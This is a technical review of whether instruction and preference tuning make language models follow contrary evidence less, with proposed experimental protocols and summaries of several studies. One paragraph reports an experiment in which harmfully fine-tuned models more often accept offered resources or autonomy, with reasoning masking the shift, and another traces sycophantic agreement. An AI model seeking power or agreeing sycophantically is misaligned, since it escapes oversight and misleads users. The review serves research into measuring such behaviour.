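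Yu and colleagues trained three instruct models on HotpotQA questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with confidence computed from semantic entropy. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruct model | 18.8% | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.173 |
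| Correctness reward | 30.8% | 0.257 | 0.809 | 0.186 |
| Correctness and calibration rewards | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.913 | 0.108 |

The correctness reward alone had little effect on calibration in this experiment, improving it slightly on the training dataset and worsening it slightly on average across all four datasets. Adding the second reward improved calibration much more, but lost about a third of the accuracy gain on HotpotQA. The combined rewards also gave the lowest average calibration error across the four datasets for the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. So training with rewards doesn't have to make semantic entropy uninformative. Since the starting models were already instruction-tuned, the experiment doesn't show whether the second reward would have preserved a base model's calibration.

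### Low entropy is not resistance to evidence

A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten may still update readily on contrary evidence, because its low entropy partly reflects where it starts. Suppose both versions of the model in the Canberra example read a passage that favours Sydney by 20 to 1, and give it exactly that weight. The untuned one ends with Canberra at 0.31 and the tuned one at 0.90, although both have shifted by 3.00 nats.

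The tuned model could also have learned to give passages more weight. If it treated this one as 1,000-to-1 evidence against Canberra, its probability for Canberra would fall to 0.15, a larger change than the untuned model's. Or it could have learned to ignore passages. Its entropy before the evidence is 0.034 nats in all three cases.

Experiments with real passages fit this. Marjanović and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's entropy and how far a passage persuaded it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave up most of its stable answers after reading two passages that contradicted them. If all ten samples agree, the starting odds have to come from token probabilities or many more samples. Measuring how far the model moves from there requires a second set of replies, with the evidence in the prompt.

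## How to compare a model before and after preference tuning

To test whether preference tuning makes a model update less, a researcher has to give the same questions and evidence to two copies of the model, saved just before and just after the tuning. Most developers release neither copy, only a base model and an instruct model, or sometimes just the instruct model. Ettinger and colleagues mention, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no public base version.

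Comparing a base model with its instruct version doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the instruct version has also been through SFT and often outcome-reward RL. The base model may also already behave like a chat model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that all the Qwen2.5 base models answered questions this way, perhaps because their pre-training text included questions joined to their answers.

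### Isolating one stage

A few open projects publish a checkpoint after every stage.

| Chain | Starting model | Checkpoints after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Mistral-7B | SFT, DPO |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, outcome-reward RL |
| OLMo 2 | its own base models | SFT, DPO, outcome-reward RL |
| Olmo 3 | its own base models | SFT, DPO, outcome-reward RL, and a version with RL straight from the base |

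The most direct way to measure the effect of preference tuning is to compare the SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint. Liu's Tulu comparison used the SFT checkpoint and the final model, which was trained with both DPO and outcome-reward RL. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists a DPO-only checkpoint that would make it possible to separate their effects. All four chains use DPO, so a result from them would not establish what RLHF with a separate reward model does.

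In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten open model series after each training stage to see whether the models reply in the user's dialect. One measure is how far replies copy a user's British spelling, where 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. For OLMo-2-7B, it was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RL. Comparing only the base and final models would not have shown that nearly half the fall happened during SFT and none during RL.

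Even a single training stage combines particular data with particular settings, but both are public for OLMo 2, so a researcher can rerun a stage and change one thing. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran its mid-training, SFT, DPO and RL stages, using the same post-training settings for the altered model and a control. The same method could test the effect of removing every pair in which a reply deals with a document from the preference data.

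Repeating a tuning stage also shows how much its measured effect varies by chance. Kou and colleagues repeated OLMo-2-1B's DPO stage with 60,000 extra preference pairs that rewarded replying in the user's dialect. Their measure rose more than in the controls in all four training runs, by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. A published chain of checkpoints contains only one run of each stage, so it can't reveal a nearly fourfold difference like this.

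### Giving both models the same prompt

Instruct models take prompts formatted with a chat template, markup that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. SFT and DPO checkpoints from one chain normally share a template, so they can receive identical prompts. A chat template can make a base model's output worse, however. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompt used the chat template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests with no template, 24.2% with Qwen's own and 7.9% with another.

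The template could also affect updating directly. *As a Language Model* (2026) cites a finding that it changes how much models trust retrieved documents. A comparison that includes a base model therefore needs three arms:

- the base model with a plain-text prompt
- the instruct model with the same plain-text prompt
- the instruct model with its chat template

The first two arms differ only in weights, and the last two only in format. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces models' ancestry by comparing their replies, also found plain prompts fairer for comparing chat models with base models. But people use instruct models with the chat template, so the third arm is the best guide to how the model behaves in practice.

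A base model also needs a few worked examples to show that a short answer should follow the question. These examples should not contain passages, because if they all took their answers from passages, they would teach the model to follow passages, which is the behaviour under test. The same examples should appear in every condition and for every model, with the contrary passage just before the final question.

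Small changes in prompt layout can affect a model's replies as much as the evidence does. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the log-probability of a reply changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the original. For Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions, the average change was 1.12 nats per token for a new layout and 0.16 for a paraphrase. Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce this sensitivity, but adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always did. Averaging over several layouts would keep a single layout from determining the result.

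Both models should run at temperature 1 without sampling filters. Recommended settings can differ between a base model and its instruct version, and some software applies them automatically. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can instead increase the variance across questions, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with true-or-false questions. If the chance of a right answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance across questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4.

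Finally, turning replies into answers can create false differences between the models. A base model often answers and then writes another question, so the researcher should cut its reply at the first line break. An instruct model might write "The passage names Sydney, but the capital is Canberra", which a simple search for city names could misread. The researcher should use the same judge for both models, hide from the judge which model wrote each reply, and count four outcomes: the original answer, the new answer, another answer and no answer. Dropping refusals could hide a real change in how the tuned model responds to the passage.

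### How sharpening misleads

Tuning that makes a model more decisive can make it appear to update more or less than before, even with identical prompts. The table shows a hypothetical case in which tuning triples every log-odds and changes nothing else. It gives each model's probability for the original answer to two questions, before and after the model sees a contrary passage.

| | Before | After | Fall in probability | Log-odds shift (nats) |
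|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, base | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| First question, tuned | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.76 | 5.38 |
| Second question, base | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Second question, tuned | 0.9999 | 0.927 | 0.07 | 6.29 |

The tuned model looks almost twice as responsive as the base model on the first question, but less than a third as responsive on the second. On the first question, the passage moved the base model past even odds, so sharpening made the shift in probability larger. On the second, the passage left the base model short of even odds, so sharpening pushed the probabilities before and after the passage towards 1 and made the shift smaller. A researcher could therefore get either result by choosing easier or harder questions. Measuring the shift in log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because that shift triples on both questions.

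Tripling the log-odds does not move the switch point, because the log-odds there are zero. If the base model weighs evidence correctly, both models switch at 4 to 1 on the first question and at 19 to 1 on the second.

Running the two models at different temperatures would create the same illusion even without preference tuning, because a temperature of one third triples the log-odds of one-token answers.

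### Finding the switch point

One passage can show only whether the switch point lies above or below its strength. To find it, the researcher has to repeat each question with evidence of several strengths. For example, sources with stated accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% give likelihood ratios from 1 to 99 when there are two possible answers. (Puzzles in which a program can calculate the evidence offer a more exact scale.) For each question, the researcher fits a line:

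log-odds of the new answer = a + b × log of the likelihood ratio.

Here a is the starting log-odds and b is the change in log-odds per nat of evidence. The switch point is where the line crosses zero, at a log likelihood ratio of −a/b. The next table shows how different effects of training would change a model that starts with a probability of 0.80 on its original answer.

| Effect of training | a | b | Switch point |
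|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.39 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Triples every log-odds | −4.16 | 3 | 4 to 1 |
| Adds 3 nats to the original answer in every prompt | −4.39 | 1 | 80 to 1 |
| Halves the weight of evidence | −1.39 | 0.5 | 16 to 1 |

The last two rows both show a kind of stubbornness, one because the model has become surer of its answer and the other because it gives less weight to the evidence. The switch point alone can't distinguish these causes, so the results should include all three numbers.

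Some combinations remain ambiguous. If training tripled every log-odds and also cut the weight of evidence to a third, a would be −4.16 and b would be 1, almost the same as in the third row. Using questions with a range of starting odds helps distinguish these cases, because tripling adds more to a strong preference than to a weak one. Comparing only questions on which both models start at the same odds does not help, because after tripling, those are questions on which the tuned model had a weaker preference before training, so it would look easier to persuade.

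Some models don't switch answers even when the source is 99% accurate. The researcher should record the switch point in these cases as above 99 to 1 and compare medians, because dropping these questions would remove the cases where the model updates least. A base model may also respond weakly to a stated percentage only because it handles such instructions poorly. Repeating the test with a different scale, such as the number of independent sources that agree, from one to five, would show whether the result depends on using percentages.

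### When every sample agrees

Preference-tuned models often give answers with one meaning in every sample, which leaves the starting odds unknown. Four other readouts can help.

| Readout | Access needed | Shows which answer gained? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each candidate answer | Token probabilities for text the researcher supplies | Yes | Covers only the wordings scored |
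| Token entropy | Token probabilities for one reply | No | Mixes wording with meaning |
| Probe of internal activations | The model's weights | Usually not | May fail on new kinds of prompt |
| Stated confidence | Text only | Yes, if the question names the answer | Training can change how the model reports confidence |

The best measure, where it is available, is the probability of each candidate answer. The researcher supplies "Canberra" and "Sydney" after the prompt and reads the probability of each, which works even when one of the probabilities is one in a million. Pandere and colleagues kept only facts whose answers were single tokens and scored the same target word in the base and instruct models, so that differences in how the models split or choose words would not affect the comparison. An instruct model may be more likely to begin with "The capital is", so it helps to end the prompt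 with "Answer:" and to score several wordings. On a sample of questions where replies vary, the researcher can check that the probabilities match how often each answer appears.

Token entropy can be computed from a single reply. Liu found that it still weakly predicted errors on questions where all ten replies formed one cluster, with an AUROC of 0.603. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found it useless in models with under 3 billion parameters, where it was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 tests whether the answers were right or wrong. Mudgal attributes the low entropy to the model giving its answer more than 99.9% probability. In that case, five samples would agree more than 99% of the time, but Mudgal also reports a question on which token entropy was zero and five samples gave four different answers. The zeros may therefore reflect a fault in the measurement.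 Even when measured correctly, token entropy, like semantic entropy, can miss a change of answer from Canberra to Sydney.

Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low. Training required ten sampled replies per question, but the probe then needed only one pass through the model and worked before the model had written anything. Its AUROC for telling high entropy from low was between 0.7 and 0.95. In one test, Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without passages. They did not test passages that contradicted the model.

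A probe trained on semantic entropy may learn little from a model whose entropy is nearly always zero. Training the probe to predict whether answers are correct avoids this problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found both right and wrong answers among the many trivia questions with near-zero entropy. Combining entropy with a correctness probe usually gave better results.

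These probes often do worse on unfamiliar data. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a linear probe scored 78 on biographies like those in its training data but averaged 62 on eight other datasets, where semantic entropy averaged 67. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the information was still present in the activations, but its relation to correctness had changed. Adding a passage to the prompt or preference tuning the model could cause such a change. A probe trained on the SFT checkpoint might therefore give different scores on the DPO checkpoint even if the model's uncertainty hasn't changed.

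Stated confidence is the only one of the four measures that works with any model that returns text. The researcher asks the model for the probability that Sydney is the capital, with and without the passage. This measure is poorly suited to comparing a model before and after training, because base models may not answer sensibly and SFT or preference tuning can change how a model expresses confidence. Liu cites a finding that instruction tuning can improve stated confidence. A difference between two checkpoints could therefore mean that one reports its uncertainty better, even if both give the same answers.

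### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which removes the main advantage of candidate probabilities. Once the reasoning concludes with Sydney, the probability of "Sydney" as the next token is close to 1, even if the model would have reached a different answer on another attempt. The researcher therefore has to sample the reasoning many times and average over the final answers. Clustering should use only the final answers, because reasoning about a contradiction will usually mention both cities.

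Reasoning can also hide the effects of training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and then measured how often it declined offers of extra resources or autonomy. With reasoning on, the model declined 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the change.

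Kaplan's experiment is about harmful training, not contrary evidence, but it is a good reason to test each checkpoint with reasoning both on and off where the model allows it. Every checkpoint should have the same limit on reasoning length, and replies that run out of tokens before answering should be counted separately. If the instruct model reasons and the base model answers immediately, the comparison would confuse the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

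### The statistics

For each question, the researcher calculates the difference between the two models' shifts. If a passage shifts the SFT checkpoint by 3.1 nats and the DPO checkpoint by 2.5, the difference is −0.6. The researcher then averages these differences over all the questions. If every switch point is within the range tested, the researcher also averages the differences between the logarithms of the two models' switch points. Comparing the models on the same questions removes variation that they share, such as some passages being more convincing than others.

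Pairing works especially well when the researcher also averages over repeated replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference between two models typically has to be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

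Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, it is

n = 7.85 × (variance between questions + sampling variance) / δ².

If the target is 0.3 nats and the true differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats across questions, the formula gives about 200 questions with exact answer probabilities, which have no sampling variance. With 100 replies per prompt and answers split about nine to one, it gives about 235. With ten replies it gives roughly 580, and zero counts would also distort the estimates. Halving the target to 0.15 nats would quadruple all three numbers.

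Related observations shouldn't be treated as independent. Miller found that accounting for these relationships tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. Kaplan computed a confidence interval by resampling whole questions with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. An updating experiment should likewise keep together every layout, evidence strength and reply for one question, as well as questions that share a source document. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

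Kaplan also compared every model with a second sample from itself. About 5% of the 95% confidence intervals should then exclude zero by chance, and on one set of questions 2 of 40 did. Showing that training made no difference requires another calculation, because a small experiment also produces a wide interval around zero. The usual approach is to choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 0.3 nats, and check that the whole 90% interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3 nats.

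Resampling questions does not show whether another training run would give the same result. Testing several chains helps, although they share methods and some data. Fixing the analysis in advance also matters. Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching two stigmatised dialects in all ten chains, but they devised that test after preregistering another, which was clearly positive in only two. For one model, OLMo-2-32B, the effect changed sign after they adjusted for how probable each reply was before DPO. Differences in starting probability could affect updating in a similar way, so a comparison should report results with and without this adjustment.

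### The full protocol

1. Choose several chains with separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. Add the base and final models to see what the other stages do.
2. Before collecting data, fix the main measure, the smallest difference that matters and the analysis.
3. Select about 200 questions to which both checkpoints give the same answer without evidence, with a range of starting odds. Measure the starting odds again with fresh replies.
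4. Write one set of texts for all the models: contrary evidence at about seven strengths, neutral and supporting passages, and true corrections for questions the models get wrong.
5. Put each text into several prompt layouts. Use the shared chat template for the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and repeat with plain prompts and worked examples if the base model is included.
6. Score the candidate answers directly, and sample 100 replies per prompt at a temperature of 1 without filters for at least some of the questions. For models that reason, sample throughout, with reasoning on and off.
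7. Cluster all the replies to a question together, across models and conditions. Count other answers and refusals separately.
8. For each question and model, fit the line that gives the starting log-odds, the response to evidence and the switch point. Report semantic entropy beside them to show how decisive each model is.
9. Compute the paired differences and resample whole questions to get the intervals. Compare each model with itself as a check.
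10. Repeat the analysis for every chain and report each result, including those that disagree.

Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints provides evidence about whether DPO reduces how much the model updates on contrary evidence. The conclusion applies to RLHF with a reward model only if the training chain used that method.

| Result | Bearing on the claim that preference tuning reduces updating |
|---|---|
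| Switch points rise across chains, and the response to evidence falls | Strongest support, since the model needs more evidence and gives each piece less weight |
| Switch points rise, but the response to evidence stays the same | Supports a weaker claim: the model has probably become surer of its answers |
| Shifts or entropy change, but switch points do not | Against, because sharpening explains the change |
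| The interval for the change in switch points lies within the limit set in advance | Against any effect large enough to matter |
| Switch points rise between the base and SFT checkpoints, but not during DPO | Against preference tuning as the cause |
| Switch points fall | The reverse of the claim |

A rise in switch points can be an improvement, for example if the SFT checkpoint switched on evidence of 2 to 1 when its answers were right 90% of the time. The true corrections help to show whether the rise is an improvement, because a model that has only become less responsive to evidence will not switch on those either.

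## Whether instruction-tuned models follow contrary evidence less than base models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure updates over semantic clusters in the same model before and after RLHF. A few come close. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) tracks how retrieved text changes a model's probabilities over semantic clusters, but uses the change as a training reward. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares base and instruct models when a reply opens on a topic other than the one requested in the prompt. The mismatch raised the entropy of the instruct model's output and lowered the base model's, but an odd opening isn't evidence about a fact. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues note in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) that recent studies of agents facing conflicting information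 don't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Their own experiment does, but with toy models and rewards for solving puzzles.

The available studies compare base models with instruct models or follow a model through SFT, and they report context-following rates or similar measures. Most find that instruction tuning makes a model less likely to repeat a false claim from its prompt, but it is harder to tell whether the model has become less responsive to evidence or better at rejecting falsehoods.

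### One false sentence or a whole passage

Pandere and colleagues gave each model the same false fact in two forms. The short form is one sentence followed by the start of the same sentence, which the model has to finish: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The long form is a passage with invented support. One passage asserts that Tokyo is the capital of Russia, that the Russian government's website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there. The base and instruct versions of each model received identical tokens, without a chat template. These are their context-following rates:

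| Model | Form of the false claim | Base | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | One sentence | 0.675 | 0.263 | −0.412 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Passage | 0.983 | 0.954 | −0.029 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | One sentence | 0.645 | 0.220 | −0.425 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Passage | 1.000 | 0.878 | −0.122 |
| Gemma-3-4B | One sentence | 0.870 | 0.369 | −0.501 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Passage | 0.997 | 0.992 | −0.005 |

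When a false claim came in a single sentence, instruction-tuned models followed it 41 to 50 percentage points less often than base models in all three families, far more than chance could explain. When the claim came in a passage, every model followed it at least about 88% of the time. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models less likely to accept bare assertions, but that they still tend to accept fluent text.

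The table doesn't quite establish that the scepticism is specific to bare assertions. Suppose tuning lowered the log-odds of the false answer by 2 nats on every fact, however the claim was worded. The instruct model would then reject a single sentence that left the base model favouring the false answer by 1 nat. It would still follow a passage that left the base model favouring that answer by 6 nats, so the rate for passages would not change. The share of facts on which the passage failed actually rose, from 1.7% to 4.6% for Llama and from zero to 12.2% for Qwen.

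The two forms also differ in structure as well as in the support they offer. The passage repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question-and-answer line. The short form repeats the beginning of its own first sentence word for word, and a base model has learned that repeated text tends to continue in the same way. Base models may therefore follow the evidence partly by copying, in which case part of the drop after tuning reflects a weaker tendency to copy.

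Another weakness is that Pandere and colleagues selected facts by whether the answers were single tokens, not by whether the models knew them. A model with 3 billion parameters may well not know that Wesco International is headquartered in Pittsburgh, and if it doesn't, it isn't abandoning anything it knew when it follows the prompt. About 70% of the facts for Llama and Qwen, and 61% of those for Gemma, concern athletes and their sports, so the rates mostly describe one kind of fact.

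Still, sharpening alone can't explain why the instruct models followed one-sentence false claims less often, because Pandere and colleagues recorded each model's most probable continuation, which sharpening doesn't change. The instruct models must have started out more confident in their own answers, given the false sentence less weight, or both. Measuring each model's starting log-odds would help separate these explanations.

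### The same attention heads, with different weights

Pandere and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that determine whether it gives the answer in the prompt or the stored answer. An attention head is a small component that carries information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. Some heads mainly promote the answer in the prompt (context heads), others mainly promote the stored answer (memory heads), and many of the most influential heads do some of both. If tuning had created a new mechanism for handling conflicts, different heads should matter in the instruct model than in the base model.

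Each base model shared eight or nine of its ten most influential attention heads with its instruct version on one-sentence claims, and eight to ten on passages. Two random sets of ten would usually share none. Only two or three heads per model family switched between promoting the prompt's answer and promoting the stored one.

To check that these heads cause the behaviour, Pandere and colleagues replaced the output of the five strongest context heads with its average value. In the base models, the context-following rate for one-sentence claims fell by 0.83 for Gemma, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.31 for Llama. Doing the same to five random heads from the later layers changed the rate by 0.03 or less on average. In the instruct models, the falls were smaller (0.34, 0.12 and 0.10 respectively), at least partly because those models followed the claim less to begin with. Suppressing the memory heads raised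 the rate in every model, by 0.04 to 0.25.

The connections between components changed more than the heads did. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would mean the connections were intact and one below 0.3 would mean that tuning had replaced them. The overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, so the last two results are ambiguous. The researchers could do this analysis only for the one-sentence claims.

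Other work also suggests that tuning adjusts a mechanism the base model already has. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* identifies a single direction in one layer's activations that controls whether a model answers from its prompt or from memory. The researchers found the direction in a model they had fine-tuned for the task, and it also worked in the ordinary instruct and base models of the same family.

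*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the heads responsible for agreement with a user in base and instruct models. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late ones were the same in both. The late heads had nearly identical effects in the two models, but the average effect of the ten strongest early heads more than doubled, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the instruct model. The instruct model kept its chat template in this comparison, which may account for some of the difference. If the result holds, tuning could weaken a model's response to an unsupported sentence while strengthening its response to a user's opinion.

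These findings make it unlikely that instruct models have lost the ability to use information in the prompt. They don't show whether the new balance is better, since a model could give less weight to the same context heads whether it had become better at assessing evidence or more likely to reject good evidence.

### Nineteen ways to state a false belief

A claim can reach a model as a flat statement, a rumour, a citation or a joke. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, built a test called EoBench to find out how much the wording matters. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, replaced each true answer with a false one, and expressed every false claim in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 statements. The 19 types fall under four headings:

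- **Form:** a plain statement, a presupposition, a question, a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and three kinds of conditional.
- **Source:** an authority, hearsay or another person's belief.
- **Certainty:** "definitely" or "might".
- **Tone:** formal, informal, poetic, sarcastic, emotional, in the style of social media, or as if to a child.

After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. It counted as following the statement only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. This guards against models that tend to say no to everything. Du and colleagues dropped any fact if the model got either question wrong without the statement. They began with 18 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They excluded two that answered fewer than 10% of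 the facts correctly, which left seven pairs of base and instruct models.

In most of these pairs, the base model followed the false claims at least as often as the instruct model. The gaps were especially large for Llama's 3- and 8-billion-parameter models and for Gemma3-12B. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruct version agreed with the claims 18.1% more on average than its base version. In the smallest Llama pair, the base model followed claims much more than the instruct model did when they expressed certainty or doubt, but much less when they stated a source.

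Du and colleagues suggest that instruct models follow the claims less because instruction tuning rewards attention to what is in the prompt, but that would make them follow the claims more. Stronger memory or more caution about false statements would explain the result better. EoBench can't separate these two explanations because it doesn't record the strength of each model's initial answer.

Part of the difference could also come from the filter for known facts. A model that answered yes or no at random would pass both questions a quarter of the time, so the model may have guessed the answers to some of the remaining facts. The filter was also applied separately to each model, so the base and instruction-tuned models in a pair may have been tested on different facts. If the base model guesses more often, it will change more of its answers in response to any contrary claim.

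The effect of wording is easier to interpret. Averaged over the 16 models, appeals to authority were significantly more persuasive than a random ordering would predict, while "might" and reports of someone else's belief were significantly less persuasive. A careful reader would rank these wordings the same way. But talking to the model as if to a child, which adds no evidence, was also among the most persuasive styles. Suppositions were persuasive too, though a model that is given "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then answers that it is may only be going along with the supposition.

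These averages combine base and instruct models, so they don't show which kind responds better to the strength of a claim. The largest gaps between the two kinds were in the certainty category, where Du and colleagues' comparison averages "definitely" with "might". Those gaps could mean that tuning made models more discerning, if it mainly made them ignore "might", or harder to persuade in general, if it made them ignore both words equally.

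Larger models were harder to persuade in the Llama and Gemma families. Qwen's instruct models followed the claims at a high and fairly steady rate across sizes, except when the claims came with a source.

### A rise and then a fall during instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with its finished instruct version can miss changes during training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three base models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 steps, they tested whether the model would give an answer from the prompt that contradicted what it had learned in pre-training. They used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with no preference tuning.

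Their tests included 400 questions about fictional events, biographies of 500 real people with details swapped, and instructions to finish a famous quotation with the wrong word. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves to Herat. The model then has to name the capital of Afghanistan.

Supervised fine-tuning first increased how often the models followed the prompt, then reduced it. When Goyal and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on TULU, the share of answers that matched the prompt rose from about 30% to 60% across their tests, then fell to about 35%. On the fictional events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, and scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving long afterwards. Telling the model to answer only from the prompt did not prevent the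 decline.

By these figures, Llama2-7B followed the prompt slightly more after SFT than before it. The result shows that long training can undo an earlier gain, not that instruct models are less responsive than base models. But Goyal and colleagues used an instruction template to prompt every checkpoint, which may have confused the base model and lowered its score.

They tested several explanations for the decline, mostly with Llama2-7B and Alpaca:

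- **New facts.** SFT might have taught the model facts that contradicted the test passages. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals. Removing these did not stop the decline on questions about capitals.
- **Too few examples with documents.** Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples come with any background text. Training on those alone still produced a decline.
- **Examples in which the document is redundant.** Among the examples with background text, Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% whose replies the model could predict best without it. This time following barely declined.

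Their explanation builds on the last result. A model asked to rank players using a table of scores in the prompt needs the table, but a model asked which country Lionel Messi plays for can answer from memory, even if the prompt describes his career. Early in SFT, the model makes its largest errors on requests of the first kind, so training pushes it to read the prompt. Once it does that well, requests of the second kind account for more of the remaining error. Using memory reduces that error, so training shifts the model's attention back to memory.

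Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model, under assumptions about how it stores facts. In Llama2-7B, attention to the background text also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in answers. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence, because the decline almost disappeared when they altered the suspected cause.

### Proposed remedies

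Filtering out the redundant examples works, but many datasets don't separate the background text from the request, and the filtered models scored lower on standard benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other approaches.

The first was to add examples whose documents contradict common knowledge. Adding 10% to Alpaca made the model follow the altered biographies much more, but not the quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain true answers, fell from 76% to 62%. Adding 1% to TULU changed little. The second was to train only the weights that determine where the model attends. This helped with the fictional events but not with the biographies or quotations, and it can lower benchmark scores.

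*Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, reports that models trained on examples with supporting text rely more on the text they receive and less on memory. This fits Goyal and colleagues' general account, although their results with Alpaca show that supporting text in training examples helps only if the model needs it to answer.

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in long, irrelevant text and asked eight base models and their instruct versions to retrieve it. Most instruct models did worse than their base models when the prompt used the chat template. Without the template, their performance recovered, and some did better than their base models. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the key words with its template and 95.8% without it. As a remedy, they added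 a marker during SFT to requests that depend on supplied text, and included the same marker at inference. This improved results on such tasks with little effect on general ability.

### Better judgement or lost responsiveness

A model that rejects an unsupported falsehood is reasoning well. If it gives Moscow a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Russia, and a bare sentence naming Tokyo is 4-to-1 evidence against Moscow, Bayes' rule lowers Moscow to 0.83. Moscow should remain the most likely answer, so the ideal context-following rate on facts like this is zero. By that standard, the base models' context-following rates of 0.65 to 0.87 on one-sentence claims are probably the larger error, and instruction tuning reduced it. The instruct models' worse failure is accepting a passage that places Russia's royal palace in Tokyo.

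EoBench and the conflict prompts that Pandere and colleagues used contain only false claims, so a model that never updated would get a perfect score. Without true corrections, these tests can't show whether tuning has made a model less responsive. Ma and colleagues found that Llama became less responsive when they used DPO to make it resist false pressure. EoBench would be easy to adapt because its templates accept any fact. A researcher could pick questions that a model gets wrong and state the right answer in all 19 ways.

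Some results are hard to explain as better judgement. Goyal and colleagues asked for a quotation with the wrong last word, which didn't require accepting a false claim, yet the model became worse at this as SFT went on. Wang and colleagues' hidden sentences didn't contradict anything the models had learned. The tests in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) don't depend on false claims either; they measure how well a model adapts to examples in its prompt. On datasets with free-text answers, instruct models predicted the text less well than their base models in 117 of 144 comparisons, tied in 25 and did better in 2. A model that concentrates probability on fewer answers will tend to do worse on this measure when several answers are plausible, but accuracy also fell, which that concentration alone wouldn't explain. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that this kind of adaptability falls further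 as training pressure increases.

In Laubrock's experiment with stated shares of AI-written texts, by contrast, most post-trained models updated too much and the base models too little. A model could easily give more weight to a stated statistic and less to a bare assertion, and a single context-following rate would not show the difference.

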